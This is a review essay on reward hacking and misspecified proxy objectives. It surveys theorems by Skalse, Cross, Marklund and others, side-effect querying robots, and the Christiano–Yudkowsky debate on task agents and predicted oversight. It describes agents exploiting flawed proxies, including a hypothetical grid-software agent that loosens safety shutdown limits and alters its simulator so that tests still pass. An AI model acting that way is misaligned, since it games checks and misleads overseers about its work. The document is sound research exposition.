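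Theorem 3 makes this precise for an "efficient" agent, which doesn't waste resources and lowers an omitted attribute only to help the proxy. Suppose that utility and cost are smooth, that neither shows increasing returns, and that the proxy includes the J attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities. Then, within some region around the current state, any change by an efficient agent that raises the proxy also raises true utility. In the proof, moving resources from less sensitive to more sensitive attributes brings a gain proportional to the size of the change, while the errors from treating sensitivities as constant grow with its square, so the gain is larger when the change is small enough.

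Efficiency is essential here because without it, the principal's best guaranteed result comes from switching the agent off immediately (Proposition 3). If left on, the agent might destroy a vast amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue while still raising the proxy.

Because Theorem 3 holds only near the current state, the principal has to choose a new proxy as the world changes. Proposition 4 guarantees improvement if the agent cannot leave the safe region before the next update. If the agent changes the world at a speed below ε and the principal updates the proxy after every interval δ, the state can move at most εδ between updates, so an agent that works twice as fast needs updates twice as often. The proxy need not include more attributes as capability grows, but the principal must supply information faster. These results support the idea that an agent needs "more values" in the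 sense that it must learn more before it acts further.

Proposition 5 shows that the proxy needs only two attributes at a time if the agent also leaves every other attribute unchanged. At each update the principal names the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the process converges on the best possible state. From (1, 1, 7, 7), an update naming revenue and diversity lets the agent bring both to 5, for a utility of 18. The next update names engagement and well-being, and utility reaches 20. The principal used all four attributes over the two updates, although each proxy included only two.

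Neth thinks this requires too much of the principal. To find the most sensitive attributes, the principal would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility in each new state. People use proxies because they cannot do that. He suggests that the principal could instead watch whether things are getting worse overall and stop the agent if they are. In the recommendation example, a principal who stopped the agent as soon as utility began to fall would get very close to 20 without naming diversity or well-being. But effects can be delayed, and other events can hide them. A faster agent also does more damage before anyone notices.

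### Proxies that never reverse the true order

The results so far concern an agent that optimises its proxy completely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for protection at every step on the way. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Two objectives J₁ and J₂ are "hackable" if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

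A proxy objective is unhackable if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, so raising the proxy never lowers the true value. It may still rank two policies as equal when one is better.

Suppose that an agent can find options A, B and C, and later finds D.

| Option | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 4 |

The proxy is unhackable over the first three options, although it contains less information than the true values. Once the agent finds D, the proxy ranks the worst option first. The flaw did not matter until the search widened, which makes this a small example of Arbital's "more options, more problems."

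However, giving D any proxy value of 2 or less makes the proxy unhackable again, so the agent only needs to learn that D is no better than B or C. More generally, Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that for any finite set of policies that don't all lead to the same behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial (giving every policy the same value) nor a copy of the true ranking.

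Sometimes a designer can't leave out any detail, because the proxy guaranteed by the theorem might differ from the true ranking only by separating policies that are equally good. A simplification instead treats some policies of different value as equal and never separates equally good ones. Skalse and colleagues show that some objectives have no non-trivial simplification, even if the agent never randomises. In a simple environment with two states and two actions, they found that a simplified objective could treat some pairs of policies as equal, but treating three of the four policies as equal always made it trivial.

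Their example of a cleaning robot shows how a wider option set can require more attributes. Three rooms are equally worth cleaning, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either rewarded room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks the attic above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much. The two-room proxy has the same problem if the robot can also reach a cellar that is worth cleaning. The proxy could safely omit either the kitchen or the cellar alone, but together they are worth more than the attic, and it gives them no reward.

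A proxy is much harder to keep unhackable if the agent may choose at random. In the table, an agent could take A with probability 1/4 and C with probability 3/4. This lottery has an expected true value of 1.5 and an expected proxy value of 2.25. Option B has a value of 2 on both measures, so the proxy ranks the lottery above B even though the lottery's expected true value is lower. A proxy that is unhackable for the three options alone therefore becomes hackable once the agent can mix them.

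Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 and its corollary that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If randomised policies are included, an unhackable proxy must either be trivial or rank every policy exactly as the true objective does. A proxy that orders A, B and C correctly can still fail, because lotteries also expose errors in the sizes of the gaps between them. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely randomise.

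Skalse and colleagues cautiously infer that an objective for a narrow task will always be hackable as a stand-in for a person's broad values. Designers would then have to either encode those values, which may be intractable, or find an alternative to maximising a reward. On its face, this strongly supports the need for a fuller value model, and specifically for more precise weights.

But the theorem applies to a weak agent in a tiny environment as much as to a powerful agent, so it cannot explain why a value model that was good enough before would fail after a gain in capability. The standard is also so strict that a proxy may violate it with almost no loss to the principal. If the proxy values for A, B and C were 3, 2 and 1.01, the proxy would still be hackable, but no reversal could reduce the value to the principal by as much as 0.01. An agent that took the highest-scoring option would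 choose A, and the principal would lose nothing.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition counts policies that are excellent but score badly on the proxy. An agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to come across these policies; for example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not happen to solve climate change.

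*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a looser standard. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true objective under that policy. Optimising the proxy counts as hacking only if the true result is worse than under the base policy. If the base policy is always to choose B, the proxy in the table meets this standard while the agent knows only A, B and C, because it leads to A, but it fails when D appears. This standard is closer to what most principals want, since they can tolerate many errors in a ranking if the agent's final choice is better than what they had before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a proof that its repaired objectives cannot be hacked in this sense.

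### Errors when nothing is missing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems don't apply to a proxy that includes every attribute the principal cares about. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show that such a proxy can still lead to low true utility if it trades the attributes off at the wrong rates. Their Theorem 6.1 concerns the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the possible states are bounded, a proxy that rises with every attribute but drives true utility to η or below exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

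Cross and colleagues imagine a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the rate of exchange between them is wrong, the agent can serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely, because it always values another meal more than the satisfaction lost.

In the recommendation example, moderate errors in the weights do little harm. If the proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue twice its proper weight, full optimisation ends with a true utility of 18.9, close to the maximum of 20. If it gives revenue ten times its proper weight, true utility ends at 12.8, which is worse than the 14.1 from the proxy that left out diversity and well-being. Knowing about an attribute can therefore matter less than knowing the weights of the others.

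In another of their models, Cross and colleagues let people test whether an agent's values agree with their own across a finite set of states. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and four settings, one of which causes a crash. The agent agrees with people about the other three settings but ranks the crash highest. If people regard no state as perfect, they can rule out every error of this kind only if the agent agrees with them about every state. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and an agent that agreed with people about 99.9999% of them could still rank a crash first.

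This proof treats each setting as a separate fact to learn, but a single rule against putting two trains on the same track would cover all the crashes, however many switches there were. Cross and colleagues also stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood would require assumptions about which errors tend to remain after training.

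One error of this kind could plausibly come from mistaking a means for an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, she would welcome a healthier ice cream, but an assistant that took vegetables to be her goal would keep serving them.

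They test how much this matters in a world with three states. The agent gets a reward of 0 in the common state, −1 for each step it spends in an intermediate state, and a large reward M when it reaches the goal. It has to pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, and afterwards it returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε. The agent can choose to stay in any state except the goal.

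With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent with the correct objective keeps heading for the goal and earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the objective instead gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 rather than −1, because people value getting there. Under this objective, heading for the goal earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent stays there forever, and its true average is −1, the worst possible.

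The objective still values the goal at 100, and it covers every state. The intermediate state needs a reward of only about 1 to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues also define a general measure of this confusion by mixing the true reward r with V, the value of a state including the rewards it leads to:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV.

They prove that for any fixed degree of confusion β above zero, the agent does as badly as possible if M is large enough and ε small enough. In the example with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of about 2% is enough. But in any given environment, a small enough β does no harm, and a smaller β needs a more extreme environment to produce the worst outcome. With β at 10%, their proof uses an M above 900 and an ε below about 0.033. With β at 1%, it uses an M above 90,000.

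A common way of learning objectives from people can badly confuse means with ends. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they choose the clip that contains more reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider where each clip is likely to lead, and each clip is a single step, the method learns V instead of r. The proof assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, so collecting more answers of the same kind would not help. The agent needs answers that separate what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means.

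Marklund and colleagues expect problems when rewarding states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned objective climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to reward short periods without the compulsion. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist might keep producing brief successes without moving on to longer ones. They caution that their exact definition of confusion is probably too restrictive for real settings, and that they have proved the result only for the three-state world.

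The three-state world also shows how much the harm from an error depends on the agent's options. If the agent could not stay in the intermediate state, the faulty objective with a reward of 5 would lead it straight back to the goal, and it would behave exactly as the principal wanted.

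## How much preference information is needed, and when

The theorems on omitted attributes describe the damage an incomplete objective can do, but not how much information a principal must give an agent to prevent it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues derive a minimum in bits, which in some cases is far more than anyone could supply. The minimum applies when the principal has to provide all the information before the agent finds out what it can do. An agent that finds this out first and then asks the principal questions may need very little.

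### Counting bits

The model has a designer (the principal), an agent and an environment. An outcome is a complete course of events, and the designer's true reward r\* scores every outcome between −1 and 1. The designer gives the agent a proxy r̂, which also scores outcomes. The agent then learns how likely each of its policies is to produce each outcome and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy score. V̂ is the average true reward that results.

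The mutual information I(r\*; r̂) measures how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the agent builds its proxy from a message of fixed length, the message must be at least I(r\*; r̂) bits long. The message could be code, a list of principles or a record of people's choices between pairs of outcomes, so this limit applies to most ways of specifying an objective. Each choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so a proxy built only from such choices needs at least a million of them to contain a million bits about the true reward.

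Performance counts as catastrophic if V̂ falls below a threshold V†, which lies between two baselines. The upper baseline, V₀, is the best average reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and stay down, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline, V̄, is the average reward when a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's. For example, a superintelligent robot whose goal was to see camera images that had been randomly assigned high scores might rearrange the world into something nobody wanted.

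Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it acts at random, it will struggle to get a single change accepted. But a very capable agent rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulation tests could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

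The remaining ingredient is attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Write p for the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and σ̄ for the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues the unrelated goal. By Theorem 1, an agent can reach the threshold V† only if

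I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2),

where D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D measures how easy it is to tell apart two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2 of 0.01, D is about 2.33 bits. The table shows how the minimum changes with the inputs.

| Threshold | Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
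| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a thousand | 2,330 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.33 million |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 3.98 million |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 in a million | 29,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 2.33 trillion |

The 2.33 million bits would fit in a file smaller than most phone photographs, but people have to supply them. Someone who compared two outcomes every ten seconds would need about 6,500 hours to do so. If the attainability were one in a trillion, the same person would need 6.5 billion hours.

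### Why attainability matters so much

D is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, scaled by the threshold. The factor 1/p appears because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the agent needs alternatives. Suppose you give an assistant a list of restaurants you like, and each has a one in twenty chance of a free table tonight. A list of one restaurant will usually be useless, and on average the assistant would have to try twenty to find a table.

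Marklund and colleagues prove a simplified version in much the same way. Outcomes fall at random into, say, a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy has to pick out a good outcome in a large share of the groups. If the rewards in different groups are independent, information about one group doesn't help with any other. Each group therefore requires at least 2.33 bits on average, or at least 2.33 million bits in total.

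In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call lower baselines like their earlier one problematic, because they depend on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve, which isn't obvious. They instead compare the agent's performance with what would happen without the agent and with a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In Minecraft, where a player may have spent months building a city, the simple course of events could be a world of randomly chosen blocks or one of nothing but air. Losing the city would be a catastrophe by this definition, while a robot that knocks over a vase does only a little harm.

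This is closer to what people usually mean by catastrophe, but the proof of Theorem 1 uses the original baseline. The result is sensitive to the baseline: if a capable agent with an unrelated goal would still achieve 0.4 rather than 0.01, the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to about 29,000.

### Does a wider option set raise the minimum?

Under Theorem 1, giving an agent more policies while changing nothing else can't increase the minimum size of its value model. Attainability is a maximum over the agent's policies, so every outcome remains at least as attainable as before. The theorem therefore supports the view that a more capable agent needs a larger value model less strongly than it first appears to. New policies that raised the highest attainability from one in a million to one in a thousand would cut the minimum from 2.33 million bits to 2,330. If the agent could bring about any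 outcome at will, the minimum would be 2.33 bits, just as an assistant who can get a table at any restaurant only needs the name of one good restaurant.

Because the minimum is lower, Theorem 1 gives no reason to think that more options require more information. But this doesn't prove that the agent needs less information, since the true requirement could be well above the minimum.

The theorem instead represents capability as knowledge and optimisation. Its agent knows its environment perfectly and always chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. An agent without that knowledge can stay above the threshold by following a default policy that achieves V₀, even if it knows nothing about the designer's preferences. The theorem therefore compares an ignorant agent, which can be safe without a value model, to an agent that knows everything about its environment and may need a huge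 value model. It doesn't establish whether the amount of preference information needed rises steadily between these extremes.

A wider option set might still matter, because the theorem assumes that knowing what is attainable tells you nothing about what is good. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues point out that the present state of the world carries a lot of information about human preferences, because people have spent centuries improving it and evolved to want things it already contained, such as oxygen. The assumption is therefore doubtful for an agent that can make only small changes, since it is choosing among futures that people have largely shaped to suit themselves. It is more plausible for an agent that could rearrange almost anything. This gives some reason to expect that an agent needs more information about preferences as its power grows, but the argument concerns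 when the theorem applies, and nobody has proved how quickly the need would grow.

### Outcomes that resemble each other

Theorem 1 also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who rejects one blackout tells the agent nothing about a blackout that starts a minute later. Real preferences have far more structure. If a person's values could fit into 13,333 bits, Yudkowsky's stand-in figure, no proxy could carry more than 13,333 bits about them, so the minimum could not be 2.33 million. The large minimums therefore apply only if human values contain at least that much independent detail.

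Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption. It sorts outcomes into known groups and assumes that all outcomes in a group have the same reward, while the rewards of different groups remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group. A group's attainability is the highest probability with which the agent could end up in that group, averaged over environments.

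How much it helps to treat similar outcomes as interchangeable depends on whether they become impossible together. For example, telling an assistant that any Thai restaurant will do helps a great deal unless they all close on the same night. Suppose that in a deterministic environment each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, and each group contains a million outcomes. If outcomes are attainable independently of each other, the chance that at least one in a group is attainable is about 63%, and the minimum preference information needed drops from 2.33 million bits to 3.7. Marklund and colleagues consider the opposite extreme, in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. The minimum then doesn't change.

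For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But a designer can pick out a safe outcome without describing it in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, this takes about seven bits. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. That may be true if every possible string of log entries counts as a separate outcome. But the assumption that rewards are independent is then especially hard to believe, because most of those strings would differ in ways nobody cares about.

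Cross and colleagues proved only that catastrophic proxies exist. They expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the conditions on them are strict enough. When its assumptions hold, Theorem 1 applies to every proxy that carries too little information, including the natural ones.

### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent can do some good with very little information if it doesn't optimise too hard. Suppose that many policies look equally good before anyone knows the environment or the designer's preferences. The agent starts with an equal chance of taking any of them, then multiplies the chance of each policy by

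exp(λ × expected proxy reward)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. If λ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy. As λ rises, it concentrates on the policies that the proxy scores highest.

Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' Law, states that for any positive number of bits K, there are a proxy carrying at most K bits and a positive λ for which the agent does better than V₀. The theorem assumes only that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that there is some chance the policies that looked equally good are not. The proof uses a proxy made of a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. The noise favours good and bad policies equally often, so the first slight increase in λ helps on average.

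A made-up example shows how further increases can do harm. Of 1,000 policies, 500 have a true value of 0.5 and a proxy value of 0, and 499 have a true value of 0.7 and a proxy value of 1. The last policy, which exploits a flaw in the proxy, has a true value of −1 and a proxy value of 3.

| λ | Chance of the exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 9% | 0.53 |
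| 4 | 85% | −0.75 |

Every row has the same options and proxy, so the harm comes entirely from the agent choosing more single-mindedly. A value model sufficient for a mild optimiser can therefore be insufficient for a strong one with the same options.

The theorem doesn't include a method for finding a good value of λ, and the guaranteed improvement could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues say that, in practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a system close to its earlier behaviour or by stopping its training early. Both methods also limit how useful the system can become. Many deployed systems have stopped learning and are not explicitly maximising any objective, so the researchers leave open whether the results apply to them.

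### Supplying information on demand

The factor 1/p arises because the designer has to finish the proxy before the agent learns what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent update its proxy as it works instead, using feedback on its actions, answers to its questions and evidence from the environment. They don't prove how much information this would save, but their simplified model gives some idea.

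Suppose again that there are a million groups of outcomes, that one outcome in a hundred is safe, and that only one group is attainable. If the agent can see which group it is before asking anything, the minimum falls from 2.33 million bits to 2.33. Even if the agent simply describes attainable outcomes one at a time and asks whether each is acceptable, it has a better than even chance of finding a safe one within about 70 questions.

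The number of questions now depends on what share of the attainable outcomes is safe. If a wider search adds safe and unsafe outcomes in the same proportion as before, the agent needs no more questions. If it mostly adds unsafe ones, so that only one outcome in a thousand is safe, the minimum information needed rises to about 4 bits, and asking about one outcome at a time takes about 700 questions.

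Information supplied on demand also adds up over many decisions. An agent that meets a thousand different groups needs at least 2,330 bits, and one that eventually meets all million groups needs as much as if the designer had supplied everything at the start. Most agents will need much less information this way because they will meet only a small fraction of the possible situations. But the principal must be available and must judge each proposal correctly, which is harder for years of grid operation than for a dinner.

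### Asking about side effects

Asking about whole outcomes one at a time is inefficient because many outcomes differ in ways that don't matter. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) instead have the agent ask about side effects, which are changes it would cause that are not part of its task. In their example, a user tells a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as is safely possible. The shortest route would dirty a clean carpet. The robot could also go through a closed door, after either moving one of two boxes or taking a longer path around them. It doesn't know whether the user would mind a dirty carpet, an open door or a moved box, which might contain something fragile.

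The robot divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. Until the user says otherwise, it leaves the uncertain ones alone. It then works out which of them are worth asking about:

1. It plans as if it could change every uncertain feature. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list.
2. It plans again as if the carpet were off limits. The best plan now moves a box and opens the door, so both go on the list.
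3. It keeps ruling out combinations of listed features and planning again, until no new plan or feature appears.

The final list contains the carpet, the door and two boxes. A third box and another door never appear, because the robot would leave them alone whatever the user said about the rest. The planner is essentially applying the test for a decision-relevant preference.

The robot may be able to ask about only some of the features on its list. Zhang and colleagues let it ask about at most k of them, all at once, and have it minimise its maximum regret. For each possible set of questions, it finds the answers for which a different set would have led to a better result by the largest margin. It then chooses the set for which that margin is smallest.

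Suppose the carpet route is worth 10, the routes past the two boxes are worth 8 and 7, and the path around them is worth 5. The robot also knows a slow route, worth 0, that has no side effects. If it can ask about two features, it should ask about the carpet and the door. The worst case is that the user forbids the carpet and allows the door, but would also have let the robot move the first box. The robot then gets 5 when it could have had 8, a regret of 3. If it had asked about the first box and the door instead, its regret could have been 10, because the user might have forbidden both but been willing to let it dirty the carpet.

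Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 small simulated offices, each with 10 carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. Wherever they could compare it with an exhaustive search, it found an equally good set of questions in much less time. It did better than asking random questions or using a simpler greedy method, especially when there were many more relevant carpets than the robot could ask about. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, choosing carefully made little difference.

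### Do more plans mean more questions?

The number of possible plans can grow much faster than the number of questions the robot needs to ask. With 20 relevant features, there are more than a million combinations of permissions, and each could have a different best plan. But the robot needs at most 20 yes-or-no answers to know which combination applies. Most of the work is in planning, which in the worst case has to be done for every combination.

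A new plan adds to the list of questions only if it would be best under some set of answers and changes an uncertain feature that isn't already on the list. A new plan can also shorten the list. A fast new route with no side effects would remove every question, as the colleague's lift did on the trip across town.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, study a robot that starts with no plan it knows to be safe. It asks whether it may change one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. In one example, the robot has two routes. Both change feature A, one also changes B, and the other also changes C. There is a 50% chance that the user allows A, and a 60% chance each for B and C. A robot that starts with the features most likely to be allowed asks 2.24 questions on average. Starting with A reduces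 this to 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

Suppose there is also a third route, which changes only a new feature, D. If the user is 90% likely to allow D, the robot should ask about it first, and the average number of questions falls to about 1.2. If the user is only 10% likely to allow D, the average rises to about 2.3, because the robot has to ask about D before it can conclude that no safe route exists. An extra option can therefore reduce or increase the number of questions, depending on how likely the principal is to accept it.

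In the simulations, the robot asked more questions when there were more carpets, but it needed far fewer than one question per carpet. Even with 40 carpets in a larger office, it asked fewer than ten questions on average. However, the robot stopped at the first safe plan, and one looking for the best plan would often have needed to ask more.

Both methods also assume that permission to change one feature doesn't depend on the others. But a user might allow inner doors to stay open only while the outside door is shut. The robot would then have to consider combinations of features, and in the worst case there are as many combinations as possible states of its surroundings. A simple permission also can't express that a dirty carpet would be worth it to save an hour but not to save a minute.

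The robot can ask about a side effect without understanding why it matters. Zhang and colleagues mention an open door that lets the cat escape. A robot that knows nothing about cats can still ask whether it may leave the door open, and the user will think of the cat. But the robot cannot ask about a change that its model of the world doesn't represent. Asking reduces how much the agent must know about its principal's values, but the agent still has to predict what its plans will do.

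### Choosing what to ask

An agent that needs to know how much something matters, rather than whether it is allowed, can stop asking its principal questions once its maximum regret is acceptably low, as in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012).

More recent methods choose questions to fill gaps in what the agent has learned. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee. The person carefully steers it away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. Their robot detects which features the demonstrations covered poorly and discards what it inferred about those features. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ in those features and explains what to look at when comparing them. In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than standard methods when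 the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, choosing questions this way and explaining them each helped, and doing both helped more. Because the robot starts with a list of candidate features, the method can more easily find features it has weighted poorly than features missing from the list.

Theories of the value of information predict that a question's usefulness depends on when an agent asks it during a long task, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes. In the side-effect example, a robot that hasn't yet planned would have to ask about boxes and doors that no good plan touches. Once it has crossed the carpet, permission to do so is no use.

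*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applies the value-of-information rule to language-model agents in simulated cooking tasks, where users have unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without examples, the agent satisfied about half, nearly as many as an agent that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions. Choosing questions well reduces how many the agent asks, but even the best version missed about two preferences in five, and the users were language models rather than people.

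The same researchers also varied how much effort ordinary reasoning models put into ambiguous questions. The models asked fewer clarifying questions as they reasoned more, apparently because they spent the extra effort on improving their answers. If this holds more widely, better reasoning alone won't lead agents to ask the right questions, and designers will have to build in that behavior.

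## Arguments that instructions and questions are enough

A human assistant can book a dentist's appointment without knowing what their employer thinks about the distant future. Some AI safety researchers expect much more capable agents to work the same way, learning only what is relevant to the task. Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*.

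An ambitious value learner, in Christiano's terms, works out what its principal wants in the very long run. If the principal died tomorrow, the learner could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. A narrow value learner works out what the principal is trying to do now. It might learn that they want an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without adding new ones. It can correct mistakes that the principal would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't adopt very different short-term goals on the theory that these would serve the principal better in the end.

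Christiano thinks it is unclear how to build an ambitious value learner even with unlimited computing power. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he suspects there is often no single fact about what they want. An ambitious learner would also have to answer questions far outside anyone's experience, such as which new kinds of creature deserve concern.

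He also raises an objection to the narrow kind. A sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any person, and people will eventually want to use those plans, so correcting recognisable errors won't be enough. His main reply is that some short-term aims stay useful however capable the machines become. People want to remain in control of their AI systems, to gain resources, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. An agent could use all its ability to pursue these aims and let its principal decide how to use the results, without any view on what the resources are for. It could also help the principal deliberate, and with that help the principal might build very sophisticated plans out of short-term steps.

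This requires the agent to have a sound concept of control, which may become more demanding as the agent takes on more. An assistant that books travel leaves its principal in control if it shows them the bill. Control is harder to define when an agent runs a company's finances, writes the reports that the owner reads and recommends the auditor. Christiano answers that the agent can keep collecting examples and asking questions as its work changes. Its value model would then grow during use and wouldn't need to be complete at the start. He expects narrow learning to simplify the problem significantly even for superintelligent systems, but says the relationship isn't yet well understood.

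*What is narrow value learning?* uses the same term in a weaker sense, to mean producing the behaviour people want in a narrow domain without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. The simplest method is to imitate a person. This approach does not solve the problem of a widening option set, because a plan nobody has seen before takes the agent outside its domain.

### Task-directed AGI

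Yudkowsky wrote that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality, but he has also argued for agents that contain much less than that. Arbital's article on task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence) contrasts such agents with a "Sovereign", a system that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. A task has an end, so an agent ordered to paint one car pink has finished when the car is pink and, if it is designed properly, sees nothing to gain from further effort. The article suggests that aiming for tasks might make a safe system "insanely difficult" to build rather than "impossibly difficult".

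One proposed type of task agent, the behaviourist genie, would be designed to understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology but to model human minds only in very limited ways. If it worked, it would be a counterexample to the idea that a more capable agent must know more of its principal's values. Arbital lists it as a possibility but gives no design for it.

Yudkowsky still recommends thinking about Sovereigns first, because people who begin with tasks may overlook problems. Those who begin with Sovereigns are more likely to end up with a complete list, and can then check which problems a task agent makes easier. Whatever its design, a task agent also gives its users great power for as long as they use it, and the temptation to misuse that power.

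In a later essay, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky says he calls alignment lethally difficult because even "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1" is too much to ask of existing techniques. He is not talking about matching exact human values. So his pessimism about task agents comes mostly from the difficulty of getting a powerful system to pursue any intended aim, and much less from the number of values it would have to learn.

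### An agent that predicts its instructions

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about task agents in a discussion beneath the Arbital article. Christiano began with the burden of consulting people. Suppose that each decision an agent refers to a person raises ten smaller ones, because the person needs advice from other AI systems, which must consult people in turn. One decision would then lead to 1,000 decisions at the third level.

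Christiano proposed replacing most of the consultation with prediction. His proposal starts with any agent that behaves safely when people are involved, which he calls a genie. The "pseudo-genie" made from it consults a person only occasionally. At every other point where the genie would have asked, the pseudo-genie predicts the answer and acts as if it had received it. Christiano claimed that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original genie would have failed too. He also claimed, more strongly, that if the person behaves sensibly, only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe. He set aside one exception, in which the agent thinks it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace its user.

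Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weaker claim. But he noted that if an agent only imagines asking a person the first 99 questions, that person may answer the hundredth differently than if they had really answered the others. He also doubted that the systems people would want to build could reliably predict their users at the most critical moments.

His reply to the stronger claim was that small, reasonable errors can add up. He imagined an agent that has a person check its work from ten different angles. If the person has a 30% chance of spotting a fatal flaw at each check, and the checks are independent, a real person will catch the flaw about 97% of the time. A pseudo-genie that always predicts the most likely response will predict ten misses in a row, although each prediction is reasonable. The agent could restore the 97% by drawing predicted responses at random with the right probabilities,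 but only if it knows those probabilities well, including for objections that people raise once in a hundred rounds.

Yudkowsky also argued that a mistake that looks obvious to a person can be a sensible inference from the evidence an AI has. In one example, a person can see into ten barrels and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth as well, which seems ridiculous to the person, who can see that it contains white balls. Greater capability helps an agent draw conclusions from earlier answers, but it can't recover a preference that those answers never revealed. Yudkowsky's reason for keeping real people involved is that such cases can occur.

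### Coarse predictions or low impact

Christiano thinks the predictions needed to avoid disaster are easy. Even a pseudo-genie with only a rough idea of its user should predict that the user won't give instructions that lead to their own death, and he doubts it is much harder to predict the same about losing control of their machines. Most other errors would make the agent do something slightly unwanted for a while, like any other mistake at work. He also suggested training a filter to recognise instructions that have even a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection from the user.

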